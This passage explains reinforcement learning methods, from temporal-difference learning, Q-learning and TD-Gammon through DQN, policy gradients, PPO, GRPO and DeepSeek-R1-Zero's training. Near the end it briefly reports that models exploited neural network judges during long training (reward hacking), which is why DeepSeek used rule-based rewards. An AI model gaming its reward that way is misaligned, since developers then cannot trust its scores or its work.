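with V equal to zero once the episode is over. The quantity in brackets is the TD error. It compares the old estimate with a slightly better-informed one, made a step later. This resembles a Bellman backup, except that the agent uses the one next state it reached instead of averaging over all the possible ones. Updating an estimate from another estimate in this way is called bootstrapping.

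In *Temporal-Difference Learning*, Sutton and Barto describe a driver who keeps predicting how long the trip home will take. The driver expects 30 minutes on leaving the office, 40 on reaching the car in the rain, 35 after a quick stretch of highway, 40 when stuck behind a truck, and 43 on entering the home street. The trip takes 43 minutes. With a step size of 1, Monte Carlo estimation would move every prediction to 43, but only after the driver gets home. TD learning would move each prediction to the next one, so the first would go from 30 to 40 as soon as the driver reached the car.

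The changes from one prediction to the next are +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0, which add up to 13, the error of the first prediction. In general, if the estimates stay fixed during the episode, the Monte Carlo error at any point is the sum of the TD errors from there to the end. TD(0) adjusts each state's estimate only for the error that appears in the next step.

With an end-of-episode reward, the TD error is V(s′) − V(s) until the final step, where it is the score minus V(s). Every update before the last therefore uses the estimate V(s′) in place of the real score.

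### Samuel's checkers program

In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) traces the idea to a checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959. After each pair of moves, Samuel's program compared its evaluations of two successive positions and used a short search from the later position to adjust the earlier evaluation. It learned to play a good middle game, and fairly strong amateurs found it "tricky but beatable".

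However, the program never used the result of a game. Bootstrapping makes estimates agree with each other, and they would agree perfectly if every position had the same value. To discourage this, Samuel gave a large fixed weight to having more pieces than the opponent. Even so, the program sometimes got worse while playing against itself, and he had to set its largest adjustable weight to zero before it improved again. Sutton and Barto suggest that its evaluations may have become consistent while having little to do with winning. TD(0) avoids this by using the real score at the last step, which ties the other estimates to outcomes.

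### Two answers from the same eight episodes

Monte Carlo and TD learning can give different answers from the same data. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with eight episodes and two states, A and B. One episode starts in A, moves to B with no reward, and ends with a score of 0. The other seven start in B and end immediately, six with a score of 1 and one with a score of 0.

Monte Carlo and TD learning both give B a value of 3/4, because six of the eight episodes that passed through it scored 1. For A, Monte Carlo gives 0, since the only episode that visited A scored 0. TD learning gives 3/4, because A led to B with no reward along the way, and B is worth 3/4.

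To reach this answer, TD learning has to go through the eight episodes repeatedly, making small adjustments until the estimates stop changing. A single pass isn't enough. If the estimates start at zero and the episode from A comes first, the update for A copies B's initial value of zero.

Fitting a model of the environment to the data and solving it also gives A a value of 3/4. In the data, A always leads to B, and B ends with a score of 1 three-quarters of the time, so the Bellman equation gives V(B) = 3/4 and V(A) = 0 + 3/4. Sutton proved more generally that TD(0)'s estimates approach the values for the best-fitting model when it trains repeatedly on the same episodes. TD(0) does this without building the model. With n states, the model could need n² transition probabilities, and the usual way of solving it takes on the order of n³ steps, while TD(0) stores only n values.

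The Monte Carlo estimate fits the observed returns better, and for A it fits them perfectly. But if A and B are Markov states, what happens after B doesn't depend on whether the agent came from A, so the seven other episodes are also evidence about A, and 3/4 is the better prediction for future episodes. If the agent visited A many more times, the two estimates would converge.

### Bias and variance

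Sutton gives another example of why a later estimate can be more useful than the actual outcome. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In one game, the player reaches a new position that leads to this bad one, but wins anyway. Monte Carlo estimation treats the new position as a winning one, because the player won the only game that included it. TD learning gives it about the same value as the bad position, a 10% chance of winning.

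If the new position always leads to the bad one, both have a true value of 0.1. A single game scores either 0 or 1, so a Monte Carlo estimate from one game has a typical error of 0.3. If the player's estimate for the bad position is off by 0.05, a TD update with a step size of 1 makes the estimate for the new position off by the same amount. Monte Carlo would need to average about 36 games through the new position to reduce its typical error to 0.05.

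A complete return has no systematic error, but it varies a lot because it depends on every random event in the rest of the episode. A TD target varies less because it depends on only one random step, but it is biased whenever the estimate for the next position is wrong. In lecture slides for the University of Pisa, Bacciu notes that TD learning is usually more efficient but also more sensitive to the initial values. More visits to a position reduce the Monte Carlo error, while the TD bias shrinks only when the estimate for the next position improves.

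TD learning can also fail if the state isn't Markov, meaning that it leaves out history that affects the outcome. Suppose the player usually loses from the bad position but always wins after reaching it from the new position. TD(0) would keep giving the new position a low value, however many games the player won from it.

### TD(λ)

A program doesn't have to choose between one step and a complete episode. It could use the next n rewards and then add the estimate for the state it has reached:

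G(t, n) = r(t) + … + r(t+n−1) + V(s(t+n))

TD(λ) averages over all the possible lengths, using a number λ between 0 and 1 to set their weights. Its target at decision t is

(1 − λ) [ G(t, 1) + λ G(t, 2) + λ² G(t, 3) + … ] + λ^(H−t) G(t)

where H is the horizon, the brackets cover every length that stops before the end of the episode, and G(t) is the complete return. With three decisions left and λ = 0.5, the one-step target gets half the weight, and the two-step target and the complete return get a quarter each. Setting λ to 0 gives TD(0), and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo estimation.

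The program can spread the updates toward this target over the episode instead of waiting until the end. It keeps a fading record of the states it has visited, known as an eligibility trace. After each TD error, it applies the full correction to the current state, λ times as much to the previous state, λ² times as much to the one before that, and so on. For small step sizes, the result is nearly the same as updating at the end. With λ = 1, every earlier state gets all the later TD errors in full, which add up to the Monte Carlo error.

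Sutton compared several values of λ on a random walk through five states in a row. Each walk started in the middle, moved left or right with equal probability, and scored 1 for leaving on the right and 0 for leaving on the left. The true values of the states, from left to right, are therefore 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. Sutton tested each λ on 100 sets of ten walks. When the program presented each set repeatedly until the estimates settled, λ = 0 had the smallest error and λ = 1 the largest. When it presented each set only once, λ = 1 was still the worst, but the best value was about 0.3.

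Sutton attributes the second result to TD(0) passing information back slowly. If a walk visits three new states in a row and then scores 1, only the last state's value changes, and it takes another walk for this change to affect the state before it.

### Q-learning

The methods so far estimate the value of whatever policy the agent is following. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the values of the best policy, even while the agent is following a different one. After taking action a in state s, receiving r and reaching s′, the program makes the change

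Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + the maximum over actions a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

with the maximum equal to zero if the episode is over. All this needs from an episode is one step. It doesn't matter why the agent chose a, because the update assumes that the agent will take the best action from s′ onwards, whatever it actually does there.

The difference is large on the twenty-stage lock. If an agent presses buttons at random forever, its Monte Carlo estimate for the correct first press approaches 1/524,288, the value of that press under random play. Q-learning's estimate approaches 1, the value under the best policy.

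Taking a maximum also biases value estimates upward. Suppose ten actions each have a true value of −0.1, but the agent has tried each of them once, with random rewards that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.4 on average, so a slightly bad state looks very good. Sutton and Barto show that this can make Q-learning favor a losing action early in training. Double Q-learning, a variant, keeps two separate sets of estimates and uses one to pick the best action and the other to estimate its value. This almost completely removes the problem in their example.

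### How fast the lock's reward travels back

An agent that presses the lock's buttons at random succeeds once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. If all its estimates start at zero, updates leave the table unchanged until the first success, because every score before then is zero.

With a full-return update, the agent can learn to open the lock from a single success. All twenty right presses get a return of 1 at once, while every wrong press still has an estimate of 0, because no episode with a wrong press has ever earned a reward. From then on, the agent can open the lock by choosing the button with the higher estimate at each stage. This works even if the program averages returns over all its episodes, because the right first press then has an estimate of about two millionths, which is still higher than the wrong one's estimate of 0.

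One-step Q-learning gets much less from the same success. The program updates the nineteenth press before the agent makes the twentieth, so it copies a value that is still zero. Only the estimate for the last press changes. To pass the value back to stage 19, the agent has to press nineteen right buttons again, which takes another 524,288 episodes on average. Passing it back to stage 18 takes eighteen right presses, or 262,144 episodes, and so on. The expected total is

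2²⁰ + 2¹⁹ + … + 2 = 2,097,150 episodes

The agent can't speed this up by using what it has already learned. It can use its estimates to pick the right button only in the last few steps, and it still has to guess all the earlier buttons to reach those steps.

One-step updates only double the number of episodes, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for lucky runs of presses. The slowdown is greater when the reward is easy to reach. In a twenty-step corridor with only one way to go and a reward at the end, full-return updates give every state a value after one episode, while one-step updates need twenty.

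Eligibility traces also carry the reward all the way back after one success, but earlier presses get smaller corrections. With λ = 0.9, the first press gets about 0.135 times as large a correction as the last one. With λ = 0.5, it gets less than two millionths as much. On the lock, even this is enough to give the correct button the highest estimated value.

The program can also avoid the second million episodes by storing the successful one. Each further pass through the stored episode in its original order moves the value back one stage, so nineteen passes are enough. Sutton pointed out that working backwards is faster still, because the program updates the last press first, then uses the new value to update the one before it, and so reaches stage 1 in a single pass. Backward induction uses the same order, but here it is applied to one remembered episode. However, the program has to store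 the episode and wait until it ends.

### What discounting does to a distant reward

Researchers often use Q-learning with a discount factor γ below 1, even for tasks that end. The target becomes r + γ times the highest action value in the next state, so a reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ^k. The table shows how much a final score of 1 is worth at the first decision if the agent plays perfectly.

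| Discount factor | Episode of 20 decisions | Episode of 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.135 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Discounting doesn't change which buttons on the lock are right, because a wrong press is worth 0 at any discount factor. But in a long episode with random results, discounting can make the difference in value between a good and a bad first action much smaller than the errors in the estimates.

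Discounting can also change which policy is best. Suppose the lock had an extra button at stage 1 that ended the episode immediately with a score of 0.2. With γ = 0.9, pressing this button would be better than opening the lock, which is worth only 0.135 at that point, even though opening the lock gives a higher final score. A designer who cares only about the final score has a reason to set γ to 1, or very close to it.

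The discount factor γ and the parameter λ both make distant rewards count for less in an update. When values are stored in a table and the state is Markov, however, changing γ changes the values that TD(λ) eventually approaches, while changing λ does not.

### When Q-learning finds the right values

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the true optimal action values with probability 1 under the following conditions:

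- There are finitely many states and actions, and the program stores a separate estimate for each pair.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.
- Rewards are discounted, or every episode is certain to end eventually.

If the step sizes add up to infinity, the estimates can move any distance from a bad starting point. If their squares have a finite sum, the random variation eventually dies out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements, but the theorem also needs them to be below 1, so the program can start at 1/2. A fixed step size of 0.1 fails the second requirement, so the estimates would keep fluctuating in a problem with random results. A fixed step size works on the lock, where the same press always has the same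 effect.

The proof uses an imaginary card game. Watkins and Dayan record each of the agent's steps on a card, with the state, action, reward and next state, and stack the cards in order. To take an action, a player searches down from the top of the stack for the first card with the same state and action. With a probability equal to that card's step size, the player receives its reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below it. Otherwise, the player looks for the next matching card. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial estimate for that state and action.

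Q-learning's current estimates are exactly the optimal values for this game. As the agent gains experience, the game's probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real environment, so the estimates approach the environment's optimal values. The cards are in effect a model of the environment, although the program never has to build it. Watkins and Dayan add that reusing old steps infinitely often amounts to calculating the best policy for the observed data, much as in the example with A and B.

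For the simpler problem of evaluating a fixed policy, Sutton had proved in 1988 that TD(0)'s estimates become correct on average. Such estimates could still keep varying, just as repeated rolls of a die do even though each has an expected value of 3.5. Dayan and Sejnowski later proved the stronger result that TD(λ)'s estimates themselves converge with probability 1.

None of these results guarantees that learning will be fast. Random play on the lock tries every button infinitely often, but the agent reaches stage 20 on the clean track only once in about half a million episodes. Watkins and Dayan's theorem applies to this lock just as it does to one with two stages.

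A separate table entry is the hardest requirement to meet in a large problem. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may not converge correctly if the values are stored in other ways. Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists it as a common mistake to assume that the guarantee for tables also applies to neural networks.

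## Estimating values for states never visited

Even if the table of values for a large problem fitted in memory, it would be nearly useless, because the agent rarely visits the same state twice. Backgammon has over 10²⁰ positions. A program that plays 1.5 million games of about 55 moves each visits at most 83 million positions, fewer than one in a trillion. Soon after the opening of its next game, it will probably reach a position where the table still holds the initial guess.

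Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has far fewer adjustable numbers, called weights, than there are states. Changing one weight changes the estimates for many states, so what the agent learns in one state carries over to others, including some it has never visited.

The simplest version puts states into groups and stores one value per group. Suppose an agent moves at random along a row of 1,000 states and scores −1 for leaving on the left and +1 for leaving on the right. With ten groups of 100 neighbouring states, it has only ten values to learn, and each visit updates the estimate for a hundred states. Grouping loses some accuracy, because the true values rise almost in a straight line from left to right while the estimates rise in ten steps.

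### Updating weights instead of table entries

A linear value function describes each state by d numbers, called features, and gives each feature a weight:

V(s) = w₁ x₁(s) + w₂ x₂(s) + … + w_d x_d(s)

Shannon's chess formula is of this kind, with piece counts as its main features and weights that he chose by hand. A learning program adjusts the weights after each visit to a state:

w_i ← w_i + α [ target − V(s) ] x_i(s)

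The target is the final return in Monte Carlo estimation, and r + V(s′) in TD(0). Suppose all the weights are zero and the program wins, scoring 1, from a position where it is a queen ahead and otherwise level. With a step size of 0.1, the weight for queens becomes 0.1 and the others stay at zero. Every position with an extra queen now has a higher estimated value, even if the program has never seen it.

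A neural network can learn its own features. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a curved function. The update is the same, except that a derivative takes the place of the feature:

w_i ← w_i + α [ target − V(s) ] · ∂V(s)/∂w_i

The derivative measures how much V(s) changes when w_i changes slightly, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates it for all the weights at once. In TD learning, the target also depends on the weights, but the update treats it as a fixed number.

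With a linear function and suitably shrinking step sizes, Monte Carlo estimation converges to the weights with the smallest average squared error, counting each state as often as the agent visits it. TD(0) also converges if the data come from the policy it is evaluating, but its squared error can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest possible, where γ is the discount factor. That is 100 times when γ is 0.99. With neural networks the guarantees are weaker, since Monte Carlo training may converge to weights that are far from the best even though no small change improves them, and TD learning may not converge at all.

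Generalizing from visited states helps only if similar states have similar values. On the twenty-stage lock, a single feature, whether the state is clean or spoiled, determines all the optimal state values. But if the correct button at each stage was chosen at random, knowing the one for stage 20 doesn't help predict the one for stage 19, so the agent still has to learn all twenty separately.

### TD-Gammon

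Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, developed at IBM in the early 1990s, was an early success for this approach. Searching far ahead was impractical because backgammon has 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, which gives several hundred continuations per turn, far more than in chess (Tesauro, 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*).

In the first experiments, the network's inputs were just the numbers of White and Black checkers at each location on the board. Its four outputs estimated the chances of each side winning normally or winning a gammon, which counts double. The network chose moves for both sides by scoring every legal move and taking the best. After each move, TD(λ) adjusted the weights to bring earlier estimates closer to the new one, and at the end of the game it used the actual result instead. The weights started random, so early games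 could last thousands of moves, while games between people usually take 50 to 60.

A network with 40 units in its middle layer reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. It was as strong as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-designed features. Tesauro added those features to the new program to make TD-Gammon 1.0, and later versions trained for longer and searched further ahead.

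| Version | Self-play games | Moves searched ahead | Result against leading players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 300,000 | 1 | lost 13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 (1992) | 800,000 | 2 | lost 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 (1993) | 1.5 million | 2 | lost 1 point in 40 games |
| 3.1 (1998) | over 6 million | 3 | lost 8 points in 100 games |

Because backgammon uses dice, a few dozen games are weak evidence of skill, so experts also checked individual moves by having a computer play out each option thousands of times. By this measure, TD-Gammon 3.1 chose its moves better than its opponent, the world champion Malcolm Davis, and lost the match mainly through one bad decision to double the stakes. TD-Gammon also changed how experts play certain opening rolls. For decades they had moved a checker to an exposed point, but most switched after the program rated a safer move higher.

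The program's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is more than the difference between a good move and a slightly worse one. Tesauro found that it could still choose good moves because the possible moves in a turn lead to very similar positions. The network's estimates for these positions are all off by about the same amount, so the errors mostly cancel when the program compares them.

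Tesauro also thought the dice helped. They forced the program into a wide variety of positions and ensured that even games played with random moves eventually ended with a score. They also made the chance of winning change gradually from one position to the next, which makes it easier to approximate. He expected chess and Go to be harder because they have no dice.

Commercial backgammon programs with neural networks followed, including JellyFish in 1994 and Snowie in 1998. In 2017, AlphaZero combined self-play and a much larger network with tree search to play chess and Go.

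### DQN

The deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play Atari video games from screen images. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind presented it in 2013 and published an improved version in *Nature* in 2015. The network estimated a value for each joystick action from the last four frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way things are moving. It used Q-learning, with two additions that made training more stable.

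The first was a replay memory. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes how the program stored each step as a state, action, reward and next state, and trained on random samples from many episodes. Successive frames are nearly identical, so training on them in order would keep fitting the network to whatever was on the screen. Random sampling avoids this, and storing the steps lets the program use each one many times. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance dropped severely without the replay memory.

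The 2015 version also had a target network, an older copy of the weights, w⁻, which the program used to calculate the target:

r + γ · the maximum over actions a′ of Q(s′, a′; w⁻)

The program refreshed this copy only once every 10,000 updates, so the target stayed still in between.

Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on 49 games, using the same design and settings for each. On a scale where random play counts as 0% and a professional games tester as 100%, DQN scored above 75% on 29 of the games. Most of these games award points throughout, which makes learning easier than when the only reward is a final score. On Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, DQN did no better than random play.

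Bista covers several later improvements. Double DQN uses double Q-learning to reduce overestimation of values, and prioritised replay samples steps with large errors more often. Other versions use several steps of reward in each target, or predict the distribution of possible returns instead of the average. Rainbow combined these improvements in 2017. MuZero, published in 2020, learned a model of each game and planned with it.

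### How estimates can grow without limit

Lecture slides by Hanna at the University of Wisconsin–Madison include an example in which learning fails with only two states and one weight, w. The formula gives the first state a value of w and the second a value of 2w. The first state always leads to the second with no reward. If the episode then ends with a score of 0, both true values are 0, so the correct weight is 0.

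Start with w = 10, a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1. The target for the first state is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, so the update raises w from 10 to 10.98. But this also raises the second state's estimate, to 21.96, and the next error is even larger. Each update from the first state makes the change

w ← w + 0.1 (0.99 × 2w − w) = 1.098 w

After 100 such updates, w is about 115,000. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

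The failure requires three things together, a combination known as the deadly triad. Taking away any one of them solves the problem:

- Function approximation: if each state has its own table entry, updating the first leaves the second unchanged, so the first entry settles at 0.99 times the second.
- Bootstrapping: a Monte Carlo update uses the real score of 0 as its target, so each update from the first state multiplies w by 0.9.
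- Off-policy data, meaning data from a policy other than the one the program is evaluating: if the agent follows the evaluated policy, it updates the second state as often as the first. The second state's update multiplies w by 0.6, so a whole episode multiplies it by about 0.66.

With this step size, w grows only if the program updates the first state at least six times as often as the second. This can happen if the data come from a policy that usually takes a different action in the second state, because those steps provide no evidence about the policy being evaluated.

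The weights can grow without limit even when the environment is known. This happens in a seven-state example by Leemon Baird, even with exact Bellman backups of all the states at once, although every reward is zero and the formula can represent the true values exactly. Updating all states equally counts as off-policy because the policy under evaluation visits some of them much more often than others.

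DQN has all three ingredients, yet it usually learned. Its target network can slow divergence but doesn't rule it out. In the two-state example, if the target network's copy of w stays at 10, w rises to 19.8 and stops, but once the program refreshes the copy, w starts rising towards 39.2. The weight nearly doubles with each refresh instead of growing by 9.8% with each update, which leaves much more time for other data to correct it. In slides from 2025, Hanna notes that off-policy methods of this kind often lack guarantees of stability or convergence.

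### Good features are not enough

Optimal values can be hard to find even when a formula can represent them exactly. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved this in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*. They considered a planner with a restartable simulator and d known features, where Q⋆ is guaranteed to be a linear function of those features. Only d weights are unknown, so d well-chosen values of Q⋆ would be enough to calculate them. But the simulator returns rewards and next states, and the planner can't get an action's optimal value directly from these without knowing how to act well afterwards.

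Weisz and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, any reliable planner needs a number of simulator calls that grows exponentially with d or the horizon H, whichever is smaller. Their example uses the fact that a d-dimensional space has at most d directions at exact right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Each of these nearly perpendicular directions is the feature vector of one action, and the hidden weights point along one of them. The action with that feature vector is better than the others, which all look almost alike.

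Near the end of the episode, the difference between the special action and the rest is exponentially small, so the planner can't detect it in the random scores without an enormous number of samples. The difference is larger near the start, but there the planner has to find one action among exponentially many.

They also analysed a method that works backwards from the last stage and fits the weights as it goes. It needs roughly H⁵ d^(H+1) / δ² calls to come within δ of the best result. With 100 features and 20 decisions, that is more than 10⁴⁸ calls, so the guarantee is useful only for very short episodes.

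The only randomness in the example is in the final reward. Weisz and colleagues contrast this with a 2013 result by Wen and Van Roy for problems with no randomness, where a suitable planner takes a suboptimal action at most d times, however many episodes it plays. The lock is such a problem, and with one feature for each of its 78 combinations of state and button, the limit is 78 suboptimal actions. Text generation with an automatic checker may also have no randomness outside the model's own choices, but nobody has a short list of features in which its optimal values are linear.

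Problems with randomness are tractable if they have more structure. Weisz and colleagues list several conditions under which the number of calls or episodes grows only polynomially:

- The values of every policy are linear in the features, not just those of the best one. The planner can then evaluate its current policy, improve it, and repeat.
- The rewards are linear in the features, and the transition rule has low rank, meaning that the next-state probabilities for every action are combinations of the same few patterns. This implies the previous condition.
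- The best action in each state is better than the next best by a reasonably large margin.
- The features of every state and action are weighted averages of the features of a small number of them. The planner can measure those few and average the results, which doesn't magnify errors.

Later theory adds coverability, a condition on how widely different policies spread over the states. The first condition need only hold approximately. If the formula is off by at most ε, a planner can efficiently find a policy within about √d × ε of the best, but getting the error close to ε itself again takes an exponential amount of work. Designers can rarely check any of these conditions for a neural network, so they mostly have to find out by testing whether it works on a new problem.

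### Errors that build up over long episodes

Estimates that stay finite can still become less accurate over a long episode. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes. They tested four difficult tasks with simulated robots, including rearranging eight cubes and guiding a humanoid through a giant maze. The recordings contained up to a billion steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount.

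None of four standard methods, one of which only imitated the data, solved all the tasks, and none made any progress with the eight cubes. More data often stopped helping well before the success rate reached 100%. Making one method's networks up to 35 times larger, with up to 591 million weights, helped on some tasks but didn't solve them. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects, so the recorded behaviour was probably good enough.

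To find the cause, Park and colleagues used a lock with 256 to 4,096 stages. Each stage has two buttons, and pressing the wrong one sends the agent back to the start. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the end. The data covered all the stages evenly, so the agent never had to find the way by luck. They compared ordinary DQN, which looks one step ahead in each update, with a version that adds up 64 steps of reward before using an estimate.

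One-step DQN got worse faster as the lock grew longer. Its estimates were about as consistent with each other as those of the 64-step version, but they were much further from the true values, and the errors increased with distance from the end. Each estimate includes the error in the next one plus its own. If every update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, a chain of 4,096 updates would be off by about 41 points at the start, while a chain of 64 would be off by 0.64. Larger networks and slower learning made little difference.

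Using several steps of reward also helped on many of the robot tasks, with networks of the same size. But the recorded steps may include mistakes, which lower the estimated value of the state where the segment began. Park and colleagues therefore assume that the data are nearly optimal over short stretches.

They also shortened the problem for the policy by having a high-level policy choose an intermediate goal and a low-level policy choose the actions to reach it. With eight cubes, this split turned complete failure into some success, even when the agent only imitated the data. Their method, SHARSA, combines both ideas. It proposes several intermediate goals that resemble the recorded behaviour and picks the one with the highest estimated value, which it learns from multi-step rewards. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks.

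No method mastered all four, and more data sometimes made the results worse. Using two levels of policy shortens the chain of estimates but doesn't eliminate it, so errors can build up again in a much longer task. Park and colleagues suggest looking for simple ways to add more levels, or for methods that avoid TD learning.

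## Adjusting a policy directly from the final score

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, so the agent does not need to choose actions by their estimated values. The policy is a formula with adjustable weights, usually a neural network. After each batch of episodes, a program changes the weights to make actions from high-scoring episodes more likely. A language model is already a policy of this kind, so these methods apply to it directly.

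### The REINFORCE gradient

Let θ stand for the policy's weights, τ for a complete episode and R(τ) for its final score. The policy's average score is

J(θ) = the sum over all episodes τ of p(τ) · R(τ)

The probability p(τ) of an episode is a product in which the policy and the environment take turns:

p(τ) = P(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · …

To raise J, the program needs its gradient ∇J, the list of its derivatives with respect to the weights. The derivative of p is p times the derivative of log p, so

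∇J = the sum over all τ of p(τ) · R(τ) · ∇ log p(τ)

This is just the average of R(τ) · ∇ log p(τ) over the episodes that the agent plays. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms in that sum don't depend on the weights, so their derivatives are zero. That leaves

∇J = the average of R(τ) · [ ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇ log π(a_H | s_H) ]

The expression above no longer contains the environment's rules, so the agent needs only its own action probabilities and the score. The score can come from any source, including a non-differentiable program. Ronald Williams published the resulting algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992. It plays some episodes, averages the expression over them, and moves the weights a small step in the direction of that average.

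On the twenty-stage lock, the policy could have one weight θ for each stage of the clean track and press the correct button with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p after a correct press and −p after a wrong one. If all the weights start at zero, every p is 1/2. Episodes that score 0 leave the weights unchanged. With a step size of 1, the first success adds 0.5 to all twenty weights. This raises each p to 0.62 and the chance of opening the lock from about one in a million to about one in 13,000. One success is enough to open the lock reliably with full-return updates to a table of action values, but not with a policy gradient, which only shifts the probabilities.

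### Subtracting a baseline

REINFORCE's updates are correct on average but noisy. Suppose an episode is a single choice between two buttons, which the policy is equally likely to press. The better button scores 11 and the worse one scores 10. With a step size of 1, pressing the better button increases its weight by 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and pressing the worse one decreases that same weight by 10 × 0.5 = 5. The average change is 0.25 in favor of the better button, but the program would have to average about 440 presses to bring the typical error down to 0.25.

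Subtracting 10.5 from every score removes the noise completely, because every press now changes the weight by 0.25. A right press changes it by 0.5 × 0.5 and a wrong press by (−0.5) × (−0.5).

The number subtracted is called a baseline. It doesn't affect the average because the probabilities of all the actions in a state always add up to 1. In any state s, a baseline b adds the following to the average, apart from its sign:

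the sum over a of π(a | s) · b · ∇ log π(a | s) = b · ∇ [ the sum over a of π(a | s) ] = b · ∇1 = 0

The baseline can differ from state to state, but it must not depend on the action the agent samples there (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026, *ARCA*). A good choice is an estimate of the state's value. The score minus the baseline then estimates the action's advantage, or how much better that action is than what the policy usually does from that state.

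Another common way to reduce noise, crediting each action only with the rewards that come after it, makes no difference with an end-of-episode reward.

### PPO

The REINFORCE formula averages over the current policy's own episodes, so strictly the agent needs new ones after every update. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes several updates from each batch. For each action in the batch, it computes the ratio

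ρ = π(a | s) under the current weights / π(a | s) under the weights that produced the episode

and then maximizes the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and "clip" keeps the ratio within the given limits. With ε = 0.2, an action that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, it stops at 0.08. This discourages large changes based on old data but doesn't rule them out, because updates for other actions change the same weights.

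PPO gets its advantages from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the final score from the current state. The policy is the "actor", so this is an actor-critic method. The advantage is usually the TD(λ) target minus the critic's estimate for the current state. With λ = 1, it is the final score minus that estimate. With λ = 0, it is the TD error. In that case, a solution step that raises the critic's estimate from 0.3 to 0.6 gets an advantage of 0.3 whether or not the final answer is right.

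### Text generation as an episode

A language model's answer is an episode in which each token is an action and a checker scores the finished text. The only derivatives needed for the policy gradient are those of the model's token probabilities, which ordinary training on text also uses.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, proved that with scores of 1 and 0 and no baseline, a policy gradient step is the same as supervised training on the model's own correct answers. Policy gradient training can still do better than training on a fixed set of examples, because the model finds new correct answers as it improves. They also trained a small network to find paths through a graph of 100 points. Its answers kept getting less varied even after it had solved every training problem. A penalty for moving away from the original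 model preserved some variety but could reduce accuracy.

### GRPO

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, in 2024. It keeps PPO's clipping but has no critic. Instead, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program compares their scores. The advantage of answer i is

A(i) = ( r(i) − the group's mean score ) / the standard deviation of the group's scores

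If two answers out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The correct answers get an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a sound first step in a wrong answer becomes less likely along with the mistake that followed.

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
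|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the scores add nothing to the gradient. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the penalty for moving away from a reference model, if there is one, still has an effect. On the lock, only about one in 131,000 groups of eight random attempts would contain a success. Developers handle groups with identical scores in several ways, the simplest of which is to skip them.

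The exact numbers depend on the formula for the standard deviation (*OR Else*, 2026). Dividing by seven instead of eight when calculating the variance gives +1.62 and −0.54. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the numbers become +0.75 and −0.25, and very easy and very hard questions no longer get extra weight.

The group mean also isn't quite a valid baseline, because it includes the answer's own score. Without the division, this only shrinks the gradient, because each advantage is exactly 7/8 of what it would be if the baseline were the mean of the other seven answers.

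### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In 2025, DeepSeek showed how far a language model could improve with little more than a score for the final answer. Its model R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The developers skipped the usual step of training on worked examples. They gave the model only a short template with instructions to write out its reasoning before its answer.

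The reward added two scores with equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for following the template. Both scores came from fixed rules. For maths, a program compared the final answer with the correct one, and for code it ran a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the developers avoided a neural network judge for the reasoning because they had seen models exploit such judges during long training (reward hacking). Retraining the judge would also have taken more computation and complicated the process.

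At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO updated the weights once. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Both final figures were well above the average competitor's score.

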